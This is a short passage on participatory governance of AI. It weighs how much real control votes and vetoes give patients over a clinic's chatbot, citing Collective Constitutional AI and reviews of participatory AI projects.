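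A vote gives people more influence, but how much depends on what they vote on and how many votes they have. Two patients on a committee of five can argue their case and still be outvoted on every decision. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI gathered views from users and others on the principles for a language model, and *The urban right to AI* reports that this exposed conflicts between values. People who have a say in a product's principles still have much less control over it than its owners do.

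A veto would give patients the most protection, and it seems to be the rarest of these powers. None of the 80 projects in the 2023 review let participants rule out AI, and Mushkani classed only three of 131 as co-governance. But a general veto could let eight patients who dislike chatbots take away a service that hundreds of others use at night. A narrower veto would be easier to defend. For instance, the panel could block any sale of data, and the clinic could need the panel's agreement to renew the software contract each year. The clinic could also draw the panel by lot from its list of patients, as some citizens' assemblies do, and pay those chosen for their time and transport.
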